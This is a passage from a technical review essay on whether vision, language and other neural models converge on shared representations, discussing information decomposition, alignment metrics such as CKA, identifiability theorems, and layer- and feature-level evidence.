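Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Redundant information $R$ is available from either modality alone, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together. Each modality alone provides its unique part plus the redundant part, so $I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$ and $I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$.

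That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition. Zhao and colleagues adopt one by Bertschinger and colleagues, as do Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*. It considers every joint distribution $q$ that preserves the relation of each modality to the target but may pair the two modalities differently. Then

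$$U_1 = \min_q I_q(X_1; Y \mid X_2), \qquad S = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - \min_q I_q(X_1, X_2; Y).$$

Unique information is the smallest amount of information that the first modality adds to the second across all such pairings. Synergy is the additional information that the actual pairing provides compared with the least informative one.

The table applies this to the eight objects, with the camera as the first modality and touch as the second. The last two rows are standard test cases in which the two modalities are independent fair coin tosses. Liang and colleagues report the values for these cases.

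| Target | Redundant | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour of the object | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of the eight objects it is | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether two coin tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether both tosses are heads | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Whether information counts as modality-specific always depends on the target. For example, an image model that ignores colour works just as well for sorting objects by shape, but is useless for sorting them by colour.

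The case in the fourth row can arise with photographs and captions. Suppose a photograph shows a cube or a sphere at random, a caption names one or the other at random, and the target is whether the caption is correct. Neither the photograph nor the caption alone provides any information about the target, but together they determine it. A model of one modality cannot represent such synergistic information, so convergence between single-modality models would still leave it out.

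In the last row, each toss provides 0.31 bits about whether both are heads, because a single tail rules it out. This information counts as redundant even though the tosses are independent and no feature of one matches any feature of the other except by chance. Two modalities can therefore provide redundant information about a target without sharing anything that two models could represent alike.

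### The price of perfect agreement

An image model whose representations perfectly matched a touch model's could not encode colour. In *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They divide each modality's data into an "essence", which both modalities carry, and "nuisances", which only one carries, and show that if two representations have a CKA of 1, neither contains any information about the nuisances.

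The theorem is labelled informal, but the reason behind it is simple. If linear CKA is exactly 1, the two sets of vectors differ only by a simple change of coordinates, so the image vector can be computed from the touch reading. Since the touch reading contains no information about colour, the image vector can't either.

Almudévar and colleagues qualify the theorem by pointing out that it concerns infinite sets of inputs, and that a finite sample can give a perfect score even when nuisances are present. If every cube in the sample happens to be red and every sphere blue, an image model that represents only colour will match a touch model that represents only shape. A second qualification is that the properties one modality detects are usually correlated with those another detects. Something that feels like a lemon is probably yellow, so touch provides some information about colour. Perfectly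 aligned vision and touch models could both represent that a lemon is probably yellow, but they could not both represent that a particular lemon is green.

*Platonic Reasoning* (2026) reaches a compatible result for the joint-embedding models that Balestriero and LeCun analysed. It compares the best rotation between two encoders with the best linear map of any kind. The rotation has a larger error than the linear map if either encoder keeps modality-specific information.

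Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-Modal Representation Learning*, calculate what such agreement costs. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the representations of two modalities, and suppose that they are equal. Compare the lowest error with which anyone could predict a target $Y$ from these representations with the lowest error from the original inputs. Measured as cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, the difference is at least

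$$\Delta = |I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)|.$$

The proof uses the fact that processing data cannot add information. If the two representations are equal, both can be computed from the poorer modality's input, so together they provide no more information than that input does. The two original inputs together provide at least as much information as the richer modality. Jiang and colleagues note that the same bound holds whenever a one-to-one map connects the representations, even if they aren't equal. The bound therefore covers representations that differ by a rotation, so it also applies to the claim of full convergence.

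For the eight objects with colour as the target, $\Delta$ is 2 bits, which is all the information there is about colour. A perfectly aligned image model could therefore do no better than chance, which is one in four.

The decomposition also shows where the bound is too loose. Subtracting the two single-modality equations gives $\Delta = |U_1 - U_2|$, so equal amounts of unique information cancel. Suppose a camera registers only whether an object is red or blue, a scale registers only whether it is heavy or light, and the two properties are independent. If the target is both properties, $\Delta$ is zero, but perfectly aligned representations would contain neither property and so lose 2 bits.

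Training on many tasks, which Huh and colleagues expect to drive convergence, can instead work against it. If some of the tasks require colour, as many visual tasks do, an image model has to keep information that a touch model can't have. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves a related trade-off for models trained on paired data from two modalities. Under certain conditions on the data, an encoder cannot minimise both its misalignment with the other modality and its error on a task specific to its own modality.

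### Do models discard what they cannot share?

Almudévar and colleagues tested this in models trained explicitly to match pairs from two modalities, where discarding modality-specific information should be easiest. They used three collections of synthetic pictures, each picture paired with an exact list of properties such as an object's shape, size, position and colour. They trained one encoder on the pictures and another on the lists, using a contrastive objective like CLIP's.

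They then left one property off the list, so only the picture showed it. If training removed modality-specific information, a linear classifier should not have been able to recover the missing property from the picture's vector. In the two collections that vary colour, the classifier removed at least 54% and 69% of the uncertainty about colour. For shape, the figures ranged from 9% to 77% across the three collections, and for position from 9% to 16%.

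In a further test, they hid 100 random sets of properties for each collection. The more hidden information the picture's vectors retained, the lower the CKA between the two encoders. This correlation is what one would expect from the theorem, but it does not prove that the retained information lowered the score.

These results also weaken Huh and colleagues' argument that the limit set by missing information may not matter much in practice. Their evidence is that CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks, although its training objective targets only what images and text share. But contrastive training rewards an encoder for keeping shared information without penalising it for keeping the rest, so CLIP may do well on visual tasks partly because its image encoder has kept details that captions leave out.

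Almudévar and colleagues also found that deeper image encoders tended to retain less of the hidden information. They propose that larger models align better because they discard more of this information. Huh and colleagues instead attribute the better alignment to larger models coming closer to the best representation of reality. Almudévar and colleagues' experiment used small networks and simple pictures, so it doesn't settle which explanation fits large models.

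### From missing bits to alignment scores

Huh and colleagues suggest how their hypothesis might allow for modality-specific information. Models would converge fully if the inputs were rich enough and the models large enough. Otherwise, the poorer representation would align with the richer one only up to a cap, set by the mutual information between the inputs and by the capacity of the models. They offer this as a starting point, without a proof or formula.

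We can test the idea on the eight objects. Let the image model give each object a one-hot vector, which has eight entries, with a 1 in the entry for that object and 0 everywhere else. After subtracting the mean, these vectors vary equally in seven directions. One direction separates cubes from spheres, and the other six involve colour. The touch model's vectors vary only in the shape direction, by some amount $a$. Linear CKA is then

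$$\frac{1 \times a}{\sqrt{7} \times a} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.38.$$

Suppose short captions replace touch. They give the shape and whether the colour is warm (red or orange) or cool (blue or green), so they carry 2 bits. If a text model gives each of the four possible captions a one-hot vector, its vectors vary equally in three of the seven directions, and the score rises to $3/(\sqrt{7} \times \sqrt{3}) = \sqrt{3/7}$, or about 0.65.

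In the calculation so far, the score rises with shared information, as the proposal predicts, but that calculation assumes the image model weights all seven directions equally. Suppose its similarity table instead gives the shape direction ten times the weight of each other direction. The model still has a different vector for each object, so it still carries all 3 bits, and its mutual information with touch is still 1 bit. But its CKA with the touch model is now $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 6}$, or about 0.97.

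| Weight of shape relative to each other direction | Mutual information with touch | CKA | Mutual nearest-neighbour score, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.38 | 0.43 (chance) |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.97 | 1 |

The nearest-neighbour score is even more sensitive. If the image model gives shape any extra weight, the three nearest neighbours of a cube are the other three cubes, as in the touch model. The score is then perfect even though the touch model lacks two of the three bits. The difference would show with $k = 1$, because the touch model has no basis for ranking one cube above another.

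The number of shared bits therefore doesn't determine the CKA score. If the modalities share no information, CKA is zero. If they share only some, CKA can take any value between 0 and 1, short of 1 itself, depending on how the richer model distributes its variation.

A cap that does hold involves variance instead of bits. For each touch reading, average the image vectors of all the objects that produce it. Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of these averages and $W$ the covariance of the variation that remains around them. The CKA between the image model and any touch model is at most

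$$\frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W\|_F}.$$

This follows from a formula in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026), which uses the ratio to correct for differences between captions of the same scene. The formula gives 0.38 with equal weights and 0.97 with the extra weight on shape, so the touch model reaches the cap in both cases. An image model will align well with touch if its largest differences are ones that touch can detect, however much else it represents.

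Balestriero and LeCun study encoders whose dimensions all have the same variance, so they could state a limit as the fraction of an embedding that the shared state explains. An encoder that meets this condition can't give shape extra weight, but ordinary networks don't meet it.

The impossibility argument thus holds exactly for perfect agreement but implies very little about lower scores. A score of 0.16 between a language model and an image model does not show how much information the captions lacked, and they could still lack some if the score were 0.97.

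### What language cannot express and what it does not

The argument applies to touch and colour because a touch sensor's reading contains no information about colour. Text is harder to judge because a caption may omit something that no words could convey, or something the writer didn't bother to describe.

*Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) formally defines when a language can describe a topic without loss: its vocabulary must be able to make every distinction within that topic. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) instead measures how much speakers actually distinguish, using the mutual information between objects and the words speakers choose for them. This is zero if speakers use one word for everything, and reaches its maximum if every object gets its own expression. Suppose there are eight equally likely objects, a cube and a sphere in each of four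 colors. Calling each one "thing" conveys 0 bits, naming its shape conveys 1, and naming both color and shape, as in "red cube", conveys 3. English can describe these objects without loss, but a speaker who says only "cube" leaves out 2 bits.

Speakers have good reasons to leave things out. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes research, including work on colour terms, that treats languages as efficient compression, in which speakers keep vocabularies simple while preserving as much useful information as they can. According to *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), the optic nerve carries tens of megabits per second, while people can consciously report at most a few hundred bits per second. At 300 bits per second, it would take more than nine hours to report one second of a 10-megabit stream. Much of that stream is repetitive,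 so a clever description could be far shorter, but no ordinary caption comes close to conveying all the information in it.

One reply to the impossibility argument is that any digital photograph is a list of numbers, which can be written out as text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values from 0 to 255, and a text listing them all would determine the image exactly. Conversely, a photograph of a printed page can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

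This reply refutes the claim that text cannot carry what a photograph carries, but it does little to support full convergence, because a text model that reads pixel values has in effect received the image in a different file format. The hypothesis is interesting because it concerns models trained on what people write and models trained on what cameras record. Huh and colleagues cite work in which models trained to generate text picked up statistical patterns in other kinds of data, including images and protein structures. Such a model may well be able to learn from written-out pixels, but that wouldn't add the missing details to a caption.

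**Longer descriptions.** A more realistic version of the reply is that enough ordinary words can describe anything. This is hard to deny in principle for anything a camera records. Each independent yes-or-no detail doubles the number of scenes a description can distinguish, so twenty details can distinguish about a million scenes. Words can specify a continuous quantity such as brightness only to finite precision, but a camera's precision is also finite.

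Different writers mention different details when they caption the same scene. Kutlu models a caption's vector as a part common to all captions of the scene plus a deviation specific to that caption. In the formula for the cap, $B$ is now the covariance of the common part and $W$ that of the deviations. Suppose the common part matches the image model perfectly, and the deviations vary as much as the common part and in the same directions. With one caption per image, CKA would be 0.5. Averaging the vectors of five captions per image would reduce $W$ to a fifth and raise CKA to 0.83.

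Averaging captions can recover details that only some writers mention, but not details that all of them leave out, which might include the grain of the porch boards. Kutlu states that the corrected score compares an image with the caption people would be expected to write under given instructions, not with the scene itself. Writers could be told to describe the grain, and Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions raise alignment, but only up to a point.

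The standard test of convergence may understate how much information is specific to one modality, because it uses images and texts from the Wikipedia collection. Efros told Quanta Magazine that these contain very similar information by design, whereas most data have features that resist translation. Editors choose an encyclopedia's pictures to illustrate the text beside them, but a typical holiday photograph has no such connection to a typical paragraph.

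The third reply is that a language model learns from far more than one caption. A caption may not mention the colour of a car, but a large body of text contains a lot of information about the colours of cars and about colour in general. Huh and colleagues showed that the geometry of 20 colour words in text models roughly matches human perception. They also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who asked language models trained only on text to write code that draws pictures. The pictures were good enough to train a decent image model.

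A model trained only on text can know a good deal about how things look in general without knowing how a particular thing looks. A language model may represent the fact that cars are often silver and that silver is closer to grey than to red, but it computes the same vector for "a car" whether the car in the photograph is silver or red, while the image model computes two different vectors. Step 2 of the argument concerns a single input, so background knowledge does not change it.

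The reply does show that full convergence could mean two different things. If it means that two models represent each scene alike when one receives a photograph and the other an ordinary caption, the impossibility argument refutes it for any image model that keeps details the caption omits. If it means that the models learn the same relations among things both can represent, a colour missing from one caption does not count against it. Researchers can test this second meaning by giving the text model "red cube" and "blue cube" and checking whether it relates them as the image model does. Huh and colleagues' phrase "shared statistical model of reality" fits the second meaning better, but their main test compares vectors for individual photographs and captions.

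Even on the second meaning, a model can learn from a corpus only the distinctions that appear in it. Almudévar and colleagues imagine captions that describe every aspect of dogs except their colour, and observe that a text encoder trained on them could not learn what "brown" means, even if many of the photographs show brown dogs. Real text often mentions colour, but less precisely than an image does. A standard pixel can take any of about 16.8 million colours, while the comparison of text and images used 20 colour names.

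## The case for convergence only at shared levels of abstraction

On the middle position in the dispute, models of different modalities may converge on what both inputs convey: which objects are in a scene, what kind of thing each one is, and how they relate to one another. For example, a caption that says only "cube" leaves out the colour, but a text model and an image model can still represent the difference between cubes and spheres similarly. Koepke and colleagues summarise this position as "shared coarse semantics, not shared representations".

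The position is hard to state precisely because "level of abstraction" can mean several things. It can mean coarse categories, in which case two models would agree that dogs are unlike lorries, but not on which of two spaniels looks more like a third. It can also mean depth in a network, on the idea that early layers represent edges or individual words and later layers represent what the picture or sentence is about. Or it can mean the causes that two inputs have in common. For example, a sleeping dog is a cause of both a photograph of it and the photograph's caption, while the angle of the light affects only the photograph.

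These meanings don't always pick out the same information. The number on a footballer's shirt is a fine detail, but a photograph shows it and a caption may mention it. Whether a photograph is in black and white is a coarse difference, but captions usually leave it out. Only the causal meaning makes "shared" independent of how any particular model works, and it is the one researchers have proved theorems about.

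### Recovering the causes that two observations share

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied image encoders that learn from two versions of one picture. They divide the factors behind a picture into content $c$, which is the same in both versions, and style $s$, which may change. The first version is $x = f(c, s)$ and the second is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, where $f$ is smooth and invertible. An encoder $g$ "block-identifies" the content if

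$$g(x) = h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. Its output then contains all the information about the content and nothing else, although it may mix the individual content factors together.

Their main theorem concerns encoders with exactly as many output dimensions as there are content factors. Any such encoder that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

block-identifies the content. $H$ is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space. If the output depended on style, the two versions would get different vectors whenever the style changed, and the first term would rise. If the output ignored part of the content, it could not spread evenly over all its dimensions, and the entropy would fall. Contrastive training approximates this objective when it uses many negative pairs.

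Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the theorem to pairs from two modalities:

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are modality-specific factors, and style is anything that both modalities reflect unreliably, such as a colour that captions name loosely. Two encoders trained to match the pairs recover $c$ up to an invertible function and discard the rest. This relaxes the one-to-one assumption behind the case for full convergence, because a photograph has to determine only the factors that went into it.

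In the simulations, the learned vectors explained 95–100% of the variation in content and none of the variation in modality-specific factors. When content influenced style, the vectors also explained up to 89% of the variation in style, because content then partly predicts style.

They also rendered pictures of objects such as cows and teapots, and paired them with generated descriptions. Both modalities conveyed the object's shape and position. Only the pictures showed the object's rotation, the position of the spotlight and the colour of the background, and only the text varied in phrasing. The encoders represented shape and position well once they had more than three or four dimensions, and mostly discarded the picture-specific factors regardless of the number of dimensions. But a classifier could recover the phrasing from the text vectors with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing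 among the five types of phrase. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since the theorem covers only continuous factors. That may also be why Almudévar and colleagues found so much hidden colour and shape information in their encoders, since the properties they hid also had a fixed set of values.

What counts as content depends on how the pairs are made. In another experiment with rendered objects, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on pairs of small crops from the same picture. Its vectors predicted the background colour perfectly, but identified which of seven objects was in the picture only 14% of the time, no better than chance. When they also distorted the colours, colour no longer matched reliably within a pair, and the encoder identified the object every time. By the same logic, image-text training should recover whatever captions reliably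 mention, at whatever level of detail they mention it.

Adding modalities narrows the shared part further. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) proves block-identification for any number of modalities, using a training objective that pulls each modality's vector towards the average of all the vectors. The shared part in this result contains only what every modality conveys. For example, a video's picture and soundtrack both show when a dog barks, but if the caption leaves out the timing, the timing is not part of what the three share. The shared level of abstraction therefore depends on which modalities are included.

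The theorems give only limited support for convergence between separately trained models, because they cover encoders like CLIP's, which are explicitly trained to agree. They also establish which information an encoder represents, but not the geometry of the representation. Two separately trained encoders could each block-identify the content and still give the same input different nearest neighbours, because $h$ can stretch some directions more than others. The closest result for separate training is Balestriero and LeCun's theorem about good views, which guarantees agreement up to a rotation but requires matching training pairs in both modalities.

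### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives an ecological explanation of why systems would share some representations and not others. An organism's Umwelt is the world as it perceives it. Bees, for instance, can't see red but can see ultraviolet, which lets them see an iridescence on flowers that people miss.

On this hypothesis, a system's representations are a compromise between the constraints under which it develops. These include an animal's senses, body, energy supply and goals, or a neural network's architecture, training data and objective. Systems' representations align where their constraints overlap. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and another trained to find tumours will detect different features, and neither is a worse model of the world.

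Bosch and colleagues disagree with Huh and colleagues mainly about the nature of the differences that remain between models' representations. If there is one best representation, anything that two good models don't share is an error, which should look like noise and shrink as the models improve. If representations are adapted to constraints, the differences should be systematic, and better models may keep them. Bosch and colleagues connect the second view with pragmatism in philosophy, which holds that a good representation captures the "differences that make a difference" to a system's goals.

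Much of the evidence comes from animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that work as a star compass. People also differ from one another, because learning to read or long experience with Pokémon can produce new specialised brain regions. Most image classifiers trained in the usual way rely on texture, while people rely more on shape.

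This shows that differences between perceptual systems are often systematic, but it is weaker evidence about the models in dispute. Few people doubt that a moth and a human represent the sky differently, and Huh and colleagues' claim concerns models with ample capacity and data. A network's preference for texture is systematic, but that alone doesn't show it is useful. The closest evidence is Balestriero and LeCun's finding that DINOv2, which learns from crops, agreed more with an image encoder trained on crops than with one trained on video frames.

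Bosch and colleagues also concede that some features may be universal, since echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle. They accept that a sufficiently large model might combine every Umwelt, but they expect it would need some way to select the relevant part, so only subspaces of the model would match any one animal. This would be close to partial convergence between a large general model and many narrower ones.

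Bosch and colleagues' strongest point is that researchers compare models trained on data that people selected. People took the photographs, wrote the text and named the categories, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. Alignment between image and text models could therefore reflect human interests as easily as the structure of reality. Bosch and colleagues propose training models on much less familiar data, such as smells or echolocation, to find where alignment stops. If models with very different constraints still aligned, that would favour Huh and colleagues. Without such tests, the Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute, because it lists so many constraints that one can nearly always find some overlap after the fact.

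Comparisons with human brains do not show which hypothesis is right. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, partly because larger language models tend to predict brain activity better. But one of the reviewed studies found that this advantage shrank or reversed after controlling for the larger models' longer vectors. Another found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. In any case, language models learn from human writing, so both hypotheses predict that they will resemble human brains.

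### Is language the meeting point?

In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific meeting point, arguing that models of every modality approach the structure of language. They say earlier researchers missed this because the usual alignment scores are symmetric. If an image model has a CKA of 0.4 with a text model, the text model also has a CKA of 0.4 with the image model, so the score cannot show which is closer to the meeting point.

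They use a score called cycle-kNN, which takes a round trip through both models. Start from item $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in model $Y$, and then find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of those in model $X$. The item passes if it turns up in the second step:

$$\text{Cycle}(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,i \in \text{kNN}_X(\text{kNN}_Y(i))\,\bigr].$$

This example uses the five captioned photographs from the beginning, with $k = 2$. In the text model, the truck's nearest neighbours are the surfer and the sleeping cat. In the image model, neither of those has the truck among its own two nearest neighbours, so the truck fails. The other four items pass, so the score from image to text is 0.8. In the opposite direction, only the surfer fails, so the score is also 0.8 and there is no asymmetry.

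Zhang and colleagues computed the score for 22 vision models and 29 language models on the Wikipedia collection, with $k = 10$. The average was 0.577 from vision to language and 0.566 from language to vision, a gap of 0.010 before rounding. Two unrelated models would score about 0.09 in both directions. The gap is small but consistent: the vision-to-language score was higher in 530 of the 638 pairs of models. They interpret this gap as vision moving towards language. For models of 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface, the gap towards language was 0.030.

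There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. The largest gap, 0.046, was between point clouds and vision, with no language model involved. The gap also does not grow with model size. Zhang and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness, but if language were an attractor, we would expect larger and better models to be closer to it. Comparing finished models also cannot show whether they moved toward language.

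The most serious problem comes from Zhang and colleagues' own simulations. They generated pairs of artificial datasets in eight ways, making one member of each pair more spread out than the other. The gap appeared as soon as the densities differed and grew with the difference, even though the datasets contained no language and were not converging. Language models place texts close together in the layers that align best with vision, so density alone could explain the result. A second asymmetric score agreed with the first for vision and language but reversed the direction for point clouds and vision, although they warn that this score is sensitive to the number of dimensions.

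They also report that language models resemble each other more closely than vision models do, with an average CKA of 0.904 against 0.857, and suggest that language is therefore nearer to the point of convergence. But all their language models were trained by next-token prediction, while their vision models had four or five kinds of training objective, and that difference might be enough to explain the gap. Their average mutual nearest-neighbour score between vision and language, 0.385, is also oddly high, since Huh and colleagues found a maximum of 0.16 on the same collection with the same $k$.

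The more modest claim that language limits what image and text models can share would survive these problems. Text leaves out much of what a photograph shows, so whatever the two have in common will tend to be something that text can express. This does not imply that image models converge toward language.

### Which layers and dimensions agree

If models share only part of their representations, it should be possible to find that part inside the networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared every layer of several image models with every layer of several language models. On the Wikipedia collection, agreement was concentrated in the later layers and peaked at a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. The final layers never had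 the highest score, and some scored much lower. On the same items, two image models compared with each other reached 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5.

They then compressed the vectors by keeping only the directions of greatest variance. For most models, directions accounting for 40% of the variance were enough to preserve the alignment or slightly improve it. About 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment, although the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120. On DOCCI, a collection with long, detailed captions, the models needed a larger share of the variance, though 100 dimensions of the language vectors were still largely sufficient. One would expect this if detailed captions extend the shared part into directions that short captions leave unused.

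Herbst and colleagues suggest that the discarded directions hold mainly noise and modality-specific information, but the experiment does not quite show this. The strongest 100 directions may preserve most of a model's own neighbour lists, in which case alignment would survive the compression whatever the other directions contained. Some of the information in those 100 directions is also not shared, since most neighbours still differ between models.

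The kinds of knowledge that correlate with alignment also fit the middle position. On DOCCI, language models that aligned better with DINOv3 tended to score higher on science questions (correlation 0.73) and on a broad test of academic knowledge (0.66). Their school mathematics scores were not significantly related to alignment, although Huh and colleagues had reported a relation for earlier models. Knowing what animals eat probably helps a language model arrange captions the way an image model arranges photographs, while knowing how to do long division probably doesn't.

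He, Trott and Khosla (2025) edited the inputs in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* to find out what the shared part represents. They fitted linear maps between the two models' vectors in both directions, so that they could look for asymmetries, and measured how well each map predicted vectors for items left out of the fitting. The later layers again agreed best. Early language layers could already predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well. A word is more abstract than a patch of pixels, so a vision network may need more layers to reach the same level of abstraction.

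Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not lower the scores, but removing the background did, and removing the foreground objects lowered them further. Objects and their settings therefore matter much more to the shared part than colour does, even though English has many words for colours.

The results for edited captions are harder to interpret. He and colleagues describe alignment as collapsing when they scrambled the word order, but this happened only when they predicted language vectors from vision vectors. In the other direction, scrambled captions predicted the image vectors about as well as normal captions did, so scrambling had not destroyed the information about the scene. It may just have given the language models strange input, which led them to produce vectors that are hard to predict from any source.

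Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same photograph raised the scores, as Kutlu's formula predicts, and shuffling the captions among the photographs removed the benefit. The gain levelled off at about ten captions, but each photograph had only five human captions, and a language model had paraphrased those to make the rest. Paraphrases cannot add details the original writers left out, so the plateau does not reveal a limit of language.

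### Shared and single-modality features

A finer method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the data and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it, such as pictures of zebras. If part of an encoder's representation is shared across modalities, some features should respond to both images and text.

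Most such studies examine CLIP and similar models, which were trained on captioned images, so shared features should be easiest to find there. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) scores each feature by how strongly one modality dominates it, and finds that CLIP's features fall along a spectrum rather than into two groups. DeCLIP, a variant that also trains on each modality separately, has more modality-specific features than CLIP. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that most features respond mainly to one modality.

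That finding seems to count against the middle position, but the same study found that many of these features are only weakly related to the overall difference between image vectors and text vectors. It also found that features for related concepts often form pairs, one active for images and the other for text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the autoencoder itself is partly responsible for this split. The paper shows that one concept can have somewhat different directions in image and text vectors. An autoencoder trained on both then tends to give the concept two features, which makes it look as if nothing is shared. Training a separate autoencoder for each modality and matching the features afterwards improved retrieval across modalities.

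*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also reports that standard autoencoders split their dictionaries by modality. It instead uses an autoencoder that picks features one after another. With this method, a picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" may activate different features at first, and then a shared one for "zebra". The measured proportion of shared features therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder used, and is poor evidence by itself for or against convergence.

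Deleting features and observing the effect is a better test. CLIP-like models place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of their common space, a separation known as the modality gap. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), removing the single-modality features closed this gap, and the remaining shared features were still enough to match images to captions. Some of the deleted features responded to details such as badly cropped pictures or patterns in names.

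*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies a causal test to separately trained models. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word when added to a hidden layer. It does the same for the classes of an image classifier. After a rotation, these sets of vectors approximately match across models. The paper also takes a word's vector from a text-only language model, rotates it, and adds it to a vision-language model's internal representation of part of an image. The vision-language model then reports the named object in that part of the image and nowhere else. In a classifier trained without text, the rotated vector raises the score of the right class above almost all the others.

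This is the best evidence that the models use the shared part, because the borrowed vectors change their output. It also concerns named objects, which are exactly what the middle position expects models to agree on. The classifier never saw text, but it learned categories that people had chosen and named, so the result does not distinguish between Huh and colleagues' explanation and the human-centred one that Bosch and colleagues prefer.

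### The objection that "shared" is an empty label

Suppose two models represent animals and vehicles similarly but dog breeds differently. Someone who holds that models converge only at shared levels of abstraction would say that animals and vehicles belong to the shared level and breeds do not. If the models had also represented breeds similarly, the same person could have put breeds in the shared level too. The view can be made to fit any result this way, so it doesn't explain why the models converge where they do.

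Statisticians had a similar argument about factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores with hidden variables such as "verbal ability". *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that hidden variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". If verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common, it cannot also explain why their scores correlate. Everitt still thought such variables could be useful to a scientist with a theory about them.

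The objection applies when researchers identify the shared level from alignment scores alone, but not when they specify what is shared before comparing the models. Daunhawer and colleagues decided which factors would appear in both the pictures and the text, and the results would have counted against their theorem if the encoders had represented the spotlight and ignored the shape. Similarly, He and colleagues chose edits that preserved or removed objects before measuring the effect.

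Real photographs do not come with a list of factors, but researchers can still estimate the shared part without comparing modalities. Balestriero and LeCun did this using different captions of the same photograph, and their estimates correctly ranked the text encoders by alignment with DINOv2. They also fitted a formula that predicts alignment from the amount of training data and the fraction of good views in it. Its predictions for 85 new training runs were as accurate as repeating a run with a different random seed, which would not be possible if the shared part were an empty concept.

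*Natural Latents* (2025) offers a definition that does not mention neural networks. It identifies when two agents with different internal models of the same data are guaranteed to be able to translate a hidden variable from one model to the other. The paper proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. First, the variable must account for everything the parts of the data have in common, so that once you know it, one part gives no further information about another. Second, each part alone must be enough to recover the variable.

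For the cubes and spheres, shape meets both conditions. The camera and the touch sensor each reveal it, and once you know the shape, touch gives no further information about the camera's reading. Colour fails because touch does not reveal it. Shape is therefore shared and colour is not, which is a fact about the two sensors that someone could establish before training any model.

Ordinary captions rarely meet the conditions exactly. Suppose brightness runs from 1 to 10 and people describe each photograph as either "dark" or "bright", but disagree about photographs at level 5. The caption carries information about brightness, but the only variable that can be recovered with certainty both from the photograph alone and from the word alone is one that never changes. A photograph at level 5 can get either word, so the variable must have the same value for "dark" as for "bright".

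Strictly speaking, these photographs and captions share no content, only what Daunhawer and colleagues call style. They acknowledge that content and style are hard to distinguish in such cases, and their encoders did represent some style when they had spare dimensions. Vo and colleagues write that when shared and modality-specific information are entangled like this, an encoder cannot keep all of the shared information without also keeping some that is modality-specific. For most real data, the shared level will have no sharp boundary, and where a researcher draws one will depend on how much error they are willing to accept.

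## How fine the agreement between image and text models is

Any two good models can tell a church from a frog, but it is much harder for them to agree on which of ten thousand churches is most like a given one. The benchmark that Huh and colleagues used hardly tests this finer agreement, because its 1,024 varied Wikipedia images include few that closely resemble each other. Two models can share a neighbour simply because the collection contains nothing closer.

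### What happens in a larger gallery

Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 1,024 captioned images as queries, but searched for their neighbours in larger galleries, first among up to a million Wikipedia images and then among 15 million images from the web collection LAION. They first removed duplicate images and captions, because copies make agreement trivial. The image model was DINOv2 and the text model was the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA.

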